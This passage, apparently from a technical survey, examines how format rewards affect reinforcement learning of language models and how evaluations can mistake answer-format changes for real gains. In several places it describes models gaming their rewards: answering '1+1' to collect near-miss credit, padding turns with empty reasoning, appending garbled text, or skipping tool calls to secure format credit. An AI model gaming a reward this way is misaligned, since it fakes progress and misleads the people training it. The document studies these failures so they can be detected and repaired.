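Fan and colleagues found that accuracy was lower across the benchmarks without the format reward, and that responses were drastically longer. With the reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 35.2% exact matches on six question datasets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 43.1%. The lower scores appear only in a plot. They say base models also benefited, but the figure's caption names only these two instruction-tuned models, so the evidence for base models is weaker.

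No outside tool read the tags during training, but the training program used them to find the search results that the model had written and exclude those tokens from the update. Fan and colleagues found that this exclusion improved accuracy. If missing tags prevented the exclusion, a format reward could help by making it happen more often.

Responses were shorter with the format term both here and in Zeng and colleagues' Qwen run, but accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Fan and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not improve Qwen3 models' answers to search questions, which depend mostly on knowledge. In mathematics, most of Zeng and colleagues' models became more accurate as their responses grew longer.

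### Training without a separate format reward

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left out the format reward when training Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics and reasoning problems with PPO. Their prompt described the required tags and ended with the opening tag of the reasoning section. The models often produced the right format from the start, and the share of well-formed responses rose quickly.

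Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a separate format reward. It scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base, and took about a tenth as many training steps. This shows that a strong model can be trained without a format reward, but not that leaving it out improved accuracy, because the projects also differed in algorithm and data. Hu and colleagues say preliminary experiments showed that complicated rewards were unnecessary and could encourage reward hacking, but they don't report the results of those experiments.

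The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists Open-Reasoner-Zero among the projects that kept a format reward, but the project's own paper contradicts this. The discrepancy may come from misreading the paper's plot of well-formed responses as a plot of a format reward.

Without the format reward, wrong answers scored the same whether or not they were well formed, but the correctness reward still enforced the format. The checker read only the text inside the answer tags, so a correct answer elsewhere scored 0, the same as a wrong one.

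### Comparisons from 2026

*Agent World Model* (2026) reports that rewarding correct format at each step greatly helped tool-using agents trained with GRPO and 16 rollouts per task. Without this reward, the format error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With it, the error rate quickly fell to a low level, task completion was higher and the average rollout took about 27% less time.

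In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, removing the format reward also lowered the accuracy of two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in eleven languages.

Results were less consistent for models that judge other models' answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that removing the format reward reduced the average score by 2.2 points, or by 0.7 points when the judge voted over five attempts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared two runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one with the format weight set to zero. The format reward improved agreement with the reference judgements on two general benchmarks and reduced it on two others. It also lowered a measure of the judge's susceptibility to bias from 13.6% to 10.8%.

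| Task and model or benchmark | No format reward | Format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.7 | 75.9 |
| Multilingual mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.6 | 64.7 |
| Judging with rubrics, average without voting | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| Judging, RewardBench | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Judging, JudgeBench | 42.9 | 49.7 |
| Judging, RMB | 63.4 | 60.7 |
| Judging, RM-Bench | 60.9 | 59.3 |

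In other studies, the format reward made little difference. In *STVG-R1* (2026), a study of locating objects in videos, the training curves with and without it were nearly identical. The paper attributes this to its model, Qwen2.5-VL, already using the required tags. *TPRU* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model to understand sequences of events in images, and found that performance fell only marginally without the format reward. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), removing the format reward harmed a shopping agent less than removing the reward for recommending the right products.

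### How well the model complied at the start

A format term has less effect when the model already follows the format. If every rollout in a group is well-formed, the term doesn't change the advantages. This fits the *STVG-R1* result and the larger average gain for Jin and colleagues' base models, which they say follow search instructions less reliably than instruction-tuned models.

How well a model follows the format doesn't predict whether a format rule will help or hurt its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had trouble with the format and collapsed under the penalty, while the smallest Qwen2.5 base model gained 7 to 9 points from a format reward.

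A format reward can also fail to teach the behaviour that a task needs. Jin and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that rarely searched early in training. The reasoning model reached 34.4% exact matches with PPO and 10.0% with GRPO, compared with 43.4% and 42.0% for the base model. The reasoning model presumably had a format reward, because the base model's scores come from runs with one and the paper says that both models trained under identical conditions.

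The format code may explain why this reward didn't help. It accepts a rollout that goes straight from reasoning to an answer, so a model can earn the full format score without searching. Attempting a search adds a chance of breaking the format rule. A designer who wants the model to use a tool should therefore check what score a rollout gets without calling one.

### Whether the software needs the format

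In *Agent World Model* and the study by Jin and colleagues, a malformed call prevents the agent from acting. A correctness reward already discourages such calls because they make success less likely. A format term can discourage them even when every attempt in a group fails, so it can speed up learning when successes are rare.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned search agents needed the same tags as the base models but hardly gained on average, and the multilingual mathematics models improved even though they had no tool to call. In the mathematics runs, the format may have helped the checker find answers, as it does when answers are boxed. If so, part of the gain would have come from more accurate rewards, and a more lenient checker might have produced that part without a format term.

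### Lost credit and the size of the term

Under Zeng and colleagues' gate, a correct answer that broke the format rule lost all its credit, while under the weighted rewards it lost only part. The table compares these rewards, each scaled so that a correct, well-formed answer scores 1. The relative penalty is calculated as before, using malformed answers that are also wrong.

| Comparison | Correct but malformed | Relative penalty | Effect on accuracy |
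|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | −1 | 1 | No improvement, then collapse |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | −1 | 1 | Fell later in training |
| Jin and colleagues, base models | 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.67 or 0.25 | +4.0 points on average |
| Jin and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.67 or 0.25 | +0.1 points on average |
| Fan and colleagues, Llama instruction-tuned models | 0.9 | 0.11 | Rose |
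| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | 0.5 | 1 | +4.2 and +3.1 points |

The relative penalty was 1 in both Zeng and colleagues' runs and the multilingual mathematics runs, but the effects were opposite, so the size of the penalty can't explain the results by itself. The difference could come from the credit lost by correct but malformed answers, which scored −1 in one case and 0.5 in the other, provided the checker could still read them. But Zeng and colleagues trained base models, while the multilingual study used instruction-tuned ones, and the prompts and data also differed.

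Accuracy fell in four of Jin and colleagues' comparisons even though correct answers that broke the format kept part of their credit. Withholding all credit doesn't always lower accuracy, though. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* gave no credit for a correct answer outside the tags, and its models still improved, probably because they followed the format from early in training.

Only Jin and colleagues' experiment with $\lambda$ varied the size of the format term while keeping its form fixed, and it tested one model with one algorithm, PPO. They found small values ineffective, whereas Fan and colleagues reported a clear benefit at 0.1. The algorithm could explain the difference, because even a small format term can have a large effect under GRPO, but the two studies also used different models and search methods.

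### Separating the explanations

The results show that a format term doesn't always help models with poor initial compliance, and that its relative size alone doesn't determine its effect. They don't separate the effect of lost credit from those of the model and the prompt, because no study compared a gate with a subtracted penalty while keeping everything else the same. Most of the evidence, including all twelve of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, comes from Qwen2.5 models. Zeng and colleagues warn that these models are already good at following instructions before reinforcement learning, so they may not represent other base models. Llama-3.1-8B is the only base model outside the Qwen family with a clearly documented comparison, and its result comes from a single pair of runs.

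A more informative experiment would use a base model that often breaks the format, a prompt that states the rule clearly and a checker that can find the answer anywhere in the response. The researcher would then train it with three rewards:

| Reward | Correct, well-formed | Wrong, well-formed | Correct, malformed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format term | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtracted penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
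| Gate at −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two rewards differ only in how they score a correct but malformed answer, so a gap in accuracy between them would measure the effect of losing credit for bad formatting. Repeating the experiment with an instruction-tuned version of the model would show whether the effect depends on how well the model follows the format before training. The researcher should fix the penalty in advance, use at least three seeds for each reward and report collapsed runs instead of replacing them with earlier checkpoints. Logging the share of responses that reach the length limit would also help test whether a penalty for missing boxes shortens the model's reasoning.

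## Recognising and repairing degenerate formatting

Training logs can reveal a badly designed format term during the run if they record more than the average reward, while comparing final accuracy reveals it only afterwards.

### Perfect format with no task progress

In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the model must write an expression that uses each of several given numbers exactly once and equals a target. For 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, (35 + 19) + 44 is correct. After Qwen2.5-0.5B had learned from 1,000 worked examples, a student project at Stanford University trained it on this puzzle for 100 steps, using RLOO with groups of eight rollouts. A correct expression scored 1, a readable but wrong one scored 0.1, and anything else scored 0.

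When the puzzles had five numbers, the average reward on test puzzles stayed at almost exactly 0.1 for the whole run. The model was writing readable expressions that were nearly always wrong.

Before this training, the model solved 0.41% of its attempts at these puzzles. At that rate, at most about 3% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. In the other groups, rewards can differ only because of format, so training on them reinforces readable wrong answers until every rollout is readable. After that, these groups give no signal.

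Removing the 0.1 would not have taught the model to solve the puzzles, because the groups without a success would then have had no signal from the start. The student instead gave credit for near misses. A program listed every solution to a puzzle and counted the differences $d$, in operators and numbers, between the model's expression and the nearest solution. A wrong expression that used the right numbers then scored

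$$0.1 + 0.5\,e^{-d/2}$$

The expression (35 + 19) − 44 has one wrong operator, so it scores 0.40. An expression with two differences scores 0.28, and one with four scores 0.17. Scores in groups without a success now vary for reasons related to the puzzle.

The table gives the percentages of test puzzles solved.

| Puzzles and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness and format only | With near-miss credit |
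|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, pass@1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Five numbers, pass@16 | 4.28 | 1.81 | 5.02 |
| Three or four numbers, pass@1 | 32.78 | 57.81 | 54.00 |
| Three or four numbers, pass@16 | 75.63 | 72.65 | 77.42 |

On the five-number puzzles, only near-miss credit improved on the starting model, but the evidence is weak. The test had 50 puzzles with 128 attempts at each, so the three pass@1 figures represent about 26, 10 and 63 correct answers out of 6,400. A pass@16 of 5% amounts to two or three puzzles. The project ran each reward once, and the near-miss run became unstable around step 60 before it started to recover.

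On the easier puzzles, near-miss credit lowered pass@1 and raised pass@16. In a second test on 400 puzzles, the gap in pass@1 shrank to half a point, while the lead at pass@16 was still 3.75 points. The model trained with near-miss credit tried more different equations per response. It also recovered from mistakes more often, with 30% of its correct answers following at least one wrong intermediate step, compared with 16% for the other model.

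Another student project from the same course found the reverse. It gave partial credit according to how close the expression's value came to the target, which raised pass@1 from 41.2% to 50.4% but lowered pass@16 from 63.6% to 62.0%. The sixteen attempts at a puzzle were often nearly identical, so a mistake in the first recurred in the others. Closeness in value may be a poorer guide than closeness in structure, but the projects also differed in group size and in the weight of the partial credit.

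An early version of near-miss credit rewarded any readable expression, and the model learned to answer "1+1". Restricting the credit to expressions that use the puzzle's own numbers stopped this. The method requires a program that can list every solution, which is feasible for Countdown but not for most tasks. For those tasks, easier versions or hints are more practical ways to get the first successes.

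In the logs of a run with this failure, close to 100% of outputs are well-formed but almost none are correct. The average reward settles at the score for a well-formed wrong answer, which was 0.1 here.

### Text after the answer

A loose format rule can let a response continue after it has given the answer. Tang, Cao and colleagues found this in *Ring-Zero* (2026) while training base models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for correct format. They compared two format rules on a model with 104 billion parameters, but lacked the computing resources to repeat the comparison on their largest model, which has a trillion.

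The looser rule required one pair of tags around the reasoning, with the answer somewhere after it. Responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model added garbled text after its answer and never stopped properly. The stricter rule required a second pair of tags around the answer, followed immediately by the special token that ends a response. This prevented the runaway growth, and they used it in every stage of training. They show the comparison as curves but give no numbers for it in the text.

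Under the looser rule, an answer followed by thousands of garbled tokens scores the same as one that stops. That explains why training didn't remove the extra text, but not why the text kept growing. One possible cause is that, in the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues count every token equally in the update and don't divide by the length of the response. Suppose a correct rollout has 500 useful tokens followed by 3,500 garbled ones. Seven-eighths of its weight then goes to making the garbled text more likely. Wrong rollouts with garbled endings make such text less likely, so the net effect depends on which kind runs longer. In a separate comparison, counting every token equally made responses longer, while dividing by length kept them flat. No experiment combined this change with the looser format rule, so how much it contributed to the growth is unknown.

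The stricter rule also changed the answer tags and the required ending at the same time. The paper describes its scoring in two ways. Its formula adds the accuracy and format scores, so a correct answer in the wrong format could still earn 1. But it describes the stricter rule as giving credit only to properly ended responses, so a correct answer without the required ending would earn nothing. Anyone copying the reward has to choose between the two versions.

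Growing length alone doesn't identify this failure. Tang and colleagues found that their model also wrote increasingly long responses to easy questions it already answered correctly. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but hardly raised the reward. Llama-3.1-8B's responses also grew longer without becoming more accurate before the model collapsed under a strict box rule. A training program should therefore count the tokens before and after the answer separately.

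The two kinds of growth need different repairs. For long-winded reasoning, Tang and colleagues retrained the base model on the shortest correct solutions, with redundant passages removed, and then divided each rollout's contribution by its length. Text after the answer can be repaired with a rule about where the response must end. The software could instead stop sampling at the closing answer tag, but then the model wouldn't learn to end its own responses, and the deployed system would need the same stopping rule.

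A designer can find this loophole before training by adding a thousand random characters after the answer in a correct response and scoring the result. If the altered response still gets full marks, the rule is too loose.

### Avoiding tools because a bad call is costly

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames. On each turn it can request more frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. It learned to write these requests from 2,392 examples, then learned to use them well through GRPO.

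At first, the formatting reward was about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The model soon stopped making requests and answered immediately, even when it had to guess. An immediate answer reliably earned the formatting reward, whereas a malformed request ended the attempt with a score of 0. The paper's comparison shows that the number of requests fell rapidly early in training, but the text gives no values.

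The break-even calculation for risky tool calls shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose each question has six options, so a guess is right one time in six, and looking at more frames raises accuracy to one in two. With a format reward of 1, a guess earns 1.17 on average, while an attempt that looks at more frames averages 1.5 if all its requests are well-formed. Looking is worthwhile only if fewer than 22% of such attempts fail because of a malformed request, compared with 67% without the format reward. For an agent that makes three requests per attempt, the format reward cuts the tolerable error rate per request from 31% to 8%.

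He and colleagues fixed this by dropping the format reward. A malformed request still ends the attempt, so the model cannot earn the reward for a correct answer. *InftyThink+* (2026) gives the same reason for having no format reward. Its model reasons in rounds, and a program must read each round's output to write the next prompt, so a malformed output ends the attempt. The paper adds that a separate format reward could shift training towards matching a template instead of reasoning better.

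This repair depends on the model already writing usable requests and sometimes solving the task. FrameThinker used supervised examples to get its model to that point. When agents still make many malformed calls and rarely succeed, a format reward can help, as it did in *Agent World Model*.

Tool use can fall without the model avoiding the tool. In the main FrameThinker run, which had no format reward, the number of requests dropped sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off while accuracy rose. He et al. attribute the initial drop to the model making fewer faulty and unnecessary requests. A fall that doesn't reverse is a warning sign of avoidance, especially if attempts that use the tool are more accurate than those that don't.

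Rewarding the model for using a tool can cause a different failure. He and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.2 for looking up a frame number at least once, even if the final answer was wrong. In one example, the model looked up the same moment three times, wrote circular remarks about needing to understand the question, and then answered. The bonus explains only the first lookup, since the other two earned nothing extra. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped this collapse. In their smaller experiments, the best setting gave 0.2 for a lookup and nothing for requesting frames, because a model can request irrelevant frames and still answer correctly.

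### Empty reasoning inside correct tags

A program can easily check that a response contains reasoning tags, but not that the text between them contributes to the answer. FrameThinker documents a case in which reasoning became empty, although the cause was a bonus for taking more turns, not a format reward. He and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 for each turn before the answer, up to a total of 0.6. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then collapsed around step 270. In an example from the collapsed model, the text between the reasoning tags only repeats the request that follows, and the model then gives a random answer. This output would pass a check that looked only for the tags.

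Restricting the bonus for extra turns to correct answers didn't help here, and training collapsed even earlier, around step 170. He and colleagues abandoned the bonus, concluding that it had taught the model to prolong the attempt at the expense of coherent reasoning.

A terminal reward doesn't preserve the reasoning either. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) model thinking as an action that earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model. They prove that whether reinforcement learning produces thinking depends on how the model behaves at the start of training. This suggests that training will maintain written reasoning only if the model already does better after writing it. If a model succeeds equally often with empty tags, rewarding the tags won't preserve the reasoning inside them.

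*AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a related collapse in a model that could either reason first or answer directly. With plain GRPO, the model soon answered every question directly, however difficult it was. The paper proposes a separate training signal for the token that selects the mode, so that this choice doesn't share one advantage with the rest of the response.

Reasoning can also lose its connection to the task without becoming empty. *GTR* (2025) calls this thought collapse and gives examples from agents that act on images. In one, an agent building a formula from four playing cards lists them in its reasoning as 10, 6, 5 and 9 at one step, and as 10, 5, 4 and 8 at the next.

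He and colleagues found a similar mismatch after fixing their tool bonus. In one rollout, the model learned that the relevant moment was frame 815 but then requested frames 565 to 645. In another, it reasoned that the event was near frame 4974 but requested frames 1400 to 1500. Some of these rollouts ended in a correct answer by luck, and training reinforced those.

Their repair was a rule-based program that ends a rollout and scores it 0 in any of three cases:

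- The model makes the same request twice.
- It looks up a frame number and then requests a range of frames that doesn't include it.
- The numbers in its reasoning contradict those in its request.

The paper reports that this also improved accuracy. But the program misses empty reasoning that only copies the request, as in the collapsed model, because the numbers agree and the third check passes. A minimum length for the reasoning wouldn't solve this, because the model could fill the space with repetition.

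A more direct check is to take 100 rollouts, swap in reasoning from unrelated tasks and let the model finish each one. If accuracy hardly changes, the original reasoning was contributing little. Response length is a less reliable guide, because the responses in FrameThinker's successful run also became shorter as accuracy rose. He et al. think the model was dropping the wordy style of the larger model that had written its examples.

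### What to log

Six measurements distinguish these failures from one another and from normal progress. The training program should record them at every step, separately for easy and hard tasks where possible.

- **Share well-formed** is the fraction of rollouts that follow the format rule.
- **Accuracy among well-formed outputs** counts only those rollouts. If it holds steady while the well-formed share falls, the model may be avoiding answers, as happened with token-F1.
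- **Share truncated** is the fraction of rollouts that reach the length limit.
- **Tool calls per rollout** should include separate counts of malformed and repeated calls.
- **Share of groups split only by format** counts groups whose scores differ although all their rollouts are correct or all are wrong. It assumes that format is the only other term in the reward.
- **Output diversity** needs two figures, the number of distinct answers within a group and the similarity of the reasoning across different tasks.

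Entropy, a common measure of how randomly the model chooses tokens, can't replace these two figures. In the second student project, the model with the more varied solutions ended training with the lower entropy, about 0.15 compared with 0.2. *RAGEN-2* (2026) warns that a simple measure of diversity can be high even when the reasoning varies only superficially and doesn't respond to the task. It also notes that reasoning can become templated before the agent's actions get worse, so similar reasoning across unrelated tasks may be an early warning.

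Someone should also read about 20 rollouts at regular intervals, since Tang and colleagues identified the garbled endings only by reading the outputs. The table shows the pattern to expect for each failure. Some entries are inferred from how the rewards work, because none of these projects reported all six measurements.

| Measurement | Format without progress | Text after the answer | Tool avoidance | Empty reasoning |
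|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share well-formed | Close to 100% | High under the loose rule | Rises as calls disappear | High |
| Accuracy among well-formed outputs | Flat, near zero | Flat | Close to the rate for guessing | Flat or falling |
| Share truncated | Low | Rises, with more tokens after the answer | Falls | Usually low |
| Tool calls per rollout | No typical pattern | No typical pattern | Fall and don't recover | May rise, then collapse |
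| Share of groups split only by format | High at first, then near zero | Low | High until the model stops making calls | Low |
| Output diversity | Few distinct answers per group | Responses differ mainly after the answer | Most rollouts answer immediately | Similar reasoning across unrelated tasks |

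## Testing whether the model learned the task or only the format

Training often changes where a model writes its answers, which changes how many of them the checker finds. A higher test score therefore doesn't prove that the model solves more tasks, even if the training logs show no problems.

### Splitting a gain into parsing and accuracy

If a checker counts missing answers as wrong, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share parsed} \times \text{accuracy among parsed}$$

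where the share parsed is the fraction of responses from which the checker can extract an answer. Here is an example:

| | Share parsed | Accuracy among parsed | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| After training | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Measured accuracy rises by 28 points. If only the share of outputs that could be parsed had changed, measured accuracy would have reached $0.98 \times 0.60 \approx 0.59$, so about 26 of the 28 points come from parsing alone.

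This split is approximate because the set of parsed answers changes during training. It assumes that the answers the checker missed at first were right as often as those it found. In 1,000 responses before training, the checker finds 550 answers, of which 330 are correct. The model's true accuracy also depends on how many of the other 450 responses are correct. The last column below counts as wrong the few responses still unparsed after training.

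| Correct among the 450 unparsed | True accuracy before training | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +19 points |
| 60% | 60% | +1 point |
| 80% | 69% | −8 points |

The first case is plausible if most unparsed responses ran into the length limit. The last is plausible if the model tends to leave out the box on easy problems, which it answers in a sentence. To tell these cases apart, someone has to grade the answers the checker missed.

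### Grading the same model in different ways

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct shows how misleading the split can be. The prompt asked the model to put its answers to GSM8K problems in tags, and only correct answers inside the tags earned a reward. After training on 100 problems, the share of all responses with the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, and the share with the correct answer inside them rose from 10.0% to 27.0%. The formula attributes about 11 of these 17 points to parsing and 6 to better answers. But when a second grader took the last number in each response as the answer, accuracy rose only 1.7 points, from 26.5% to 28.2%, so most of the apparent improvement in the answers disappeared too. The last-number grader agreed much better than the tag grader with a language model's reading of 500 responses. The experiment used one seed and only 50 test problems, so the exact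 sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the same effect on published models. On a question about a runner's average speed from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers gives credit only to the trained model. On 500 questions from the benchmark, the gain measured this way is 30.6 points. It is 9.8 points when the same outputs are scored with Lyu's program, which also reads answers stated in the text.

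The main analysis covers four 7-billion-parameter models that Zeng's group had trained on mathematics. Lyu tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Grading programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points, while Lyu's own program showed 4.0, so 82% of the larger gain came from answer format. When language models read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them, the share from format was 77%.

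The difference comes from how often the models box their answers. Among responses with a readable answer, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%.

The result doesn't apply to every model or benchmark. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both sets of models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and programs that read boxes showed almost no format gain. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, the format share on the multiple-choice benchmarks was about 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. Zeng and colleagues used a different prompt and a grader that also reads letters in the text, so the 82% figure does not estimate the error in their published scores. With a public grader of that kind, Lyu found a format share of 56%.

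Changing the grader can even turn a gain into a loss. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, results from public graders ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 30.6. Across all models, benchmarks and prompts, the highest and lowest gains differed by a median of 15 points. The 9.8-point gain measured with Lyu's program is probably too high, because one public grader found base-model answers on ARC-Challenge that the program had missed, and it put the gain at only 1.0 point.

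### Prompts that hide what the untrained model can do

A poor prompt can also inflate the gain from training. Rewording the small search agent's prompt had a 6.6-fold effect, and Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect in mathematics. They tested untrained models with different templates, which are the fixed text placed around each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500.

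| Untrained model | DeepSeek-R1 template with tags | Qwen template asking for a box | Four worked examples | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.2 | 33.0 | 50.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 50.6 | 61.6 | 69.0 |

With the first template, the larger model could gain 69 points in training just by recovering what it could already do without a template. Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly matched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, but could not confirm this. Llama and DeepSeek base models, however, were more likely to answer the question when given a suitable template.

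The answer format has a smaller effect on models that already follow instructions. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded four such models with answers in tags and in boxes. On GSM8K, using tags instead of boxes lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 models by 7.3 and 7.0 points, but changed the scores of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B by less than 1.5 points.

They also compared the two formats after GRPO training with a prompt that asks for tags. These are the GSM8K scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

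| Training | Answer in tags | Answer in a box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 73.8 |
| On DAPO's competition problems | 47.4 | 57.6 |
| On GSM8K | 81.4 | 79.8 |

Qwen2.5's developers report 73.2% for this model with boxes, so the 47.4% in the second row looks like a loss of 25.8 points. Shi and colleagues attribute about 28% of the drop to the change of format and 72% to training on a different kind of problem. They calculate this with the format changed first and the model trained second. If the training comes first, the format accounts for 39% of the drop in the same table. The split has no single correct value when the two effects interact, as with the split between parsing and accuracy.

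A useful way to test a gain is to measure it again with a different answer format. Training on GSM8K added 14.9 points when the model answered in tags but only 6.0 points when it answered in a box, so more than half the gain depended on the format. Training and testing on MATH problems instead added 5.9 and 5.3 points respectively, so almost all of the improvement carried over.

### Training with a format reward or random scores

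A more direct way to estimate how much format contributes is to reward only format during training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO. They kept the problems and training settings the same and changed only the rule for scoring a response 1 or 0. The format reward gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box. Another reward gave 1 to half the responses at random, and a third gave 1 only to responses that matched a known wrong answer. The majority-vote reward accepted the answer that the model had given most often in 64 attempts before this training.

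The untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Known wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Non-empty box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

By the end of the runs, the format reward had produced about 47% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Halfway through, it had produced 76%, so the comparison depends on when the runs stop.

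The non-random rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse when rewarded for correct formatting, for wrong answers or at random. OLMo2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

Better parsing probably doesn't explain all of the format reward's effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Every reward in the table at first raised the share of responses with code, usually to about 90%. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to boxed responses without Python, accuracy no longer improved. If the gain had come only from boxing answers, accuracy should still have improved, unless avoiding code lowered it as much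 as boxing raised it.

Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, slightly more than the gain from 300 steps of training on format. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. A gain from choosing a better method is useful, but a prompt may produce it without training.

The starting score of 49.4% may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. According to Lyu, they found that most of the papers' scores were too low, partly because of answer format and parsing. The template results also suggest that the starting score was too low. Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same untrained model without a template, which is higher than the 63.2% that Shao and colleagues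 reached with the format reward. Relative to 69.0%, the gain from rewarding correct answers would be only about 9.5 points. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different evaluation settings and the trained model might also have improved with a better prompt.

### Training on a single problem

In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one problem with a known answer raised its MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, nearly as much as training on the full dataset. One problem can't teach the range of mathematics in the test, so most of the gain must come from general habits, such as finishing with a readable answer or using a method the model already knows.

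Yiping Wang and others, who introduced training on a single example, tested how much of the resulting gain came from format. According to Lyu, a reward for format alone recovered most of it. Shao and colleagues repeated single-example training on other model families and found that it often brought no improvement. A large gain from very little data is therefore a reason to suspect that the model is changing its format or method instead of learning new mathematics.

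Two 2026 studies that Lyu summarises found a similar effect with ordinary training sets. Du and others report that most of what carries over from training on GSM8K to MATH-500 is format. Chang and others report that most of the gain under strict grading on the training domain came from strict scores catching up with lenient ones. Lyu's finding of almost no format gain in mathematics therefore may not hold for models that box their answers less consistently before training.

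### The dispute over contaminated benchmarks

Random scores contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random scores to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change a token's probability. Advantages from random scores average zero, but clipping blocks some changes more than others. The net effect favours text that the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math included code. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although it rose or fell by chance in individual runs.

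A second explanation is contamination: the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which a model gets the first 60% of a problem's text and has to supply the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems this way, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Contamination alone doesn't explain why the score rises, because any memorised answers were already in the model before reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to the contamination concern by noting that none of its training datasets appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorised the test set.

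The results on newer problems are consistent with contamination. On the 2024 AIME, the format reward in *Spurious Rewards* added 10.3 points, while rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' knowledge cutoff, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

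According to Gupta and Joshi, a third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help strong models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested OLMo-2 checkpoints with random rewards. One checkpoint changed more than another even though both learned from the same rollouts and scores. The effect also depended on whether the prompt included instructions to solve a mathematics problem. These results support the view that the starting model and prompt matter, but they don't show how much of Qwen's gain comes from memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

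### A test procedure

A designer should run these tests in order, because the first two need no further training and may already account for the gain. The designer should also set aside some problems for choosing prompts and use the rest only for the final comparison.

1. **Tune the untrained model's prompt.** Try about ten prompts, including the question alone and a few worked examples, and give the trained model the same number of tries. If the untrained model's best prompt closes the gap, training has achieved little that an instruction could not. If a gap remains, use each model's best prompt in the later tests.

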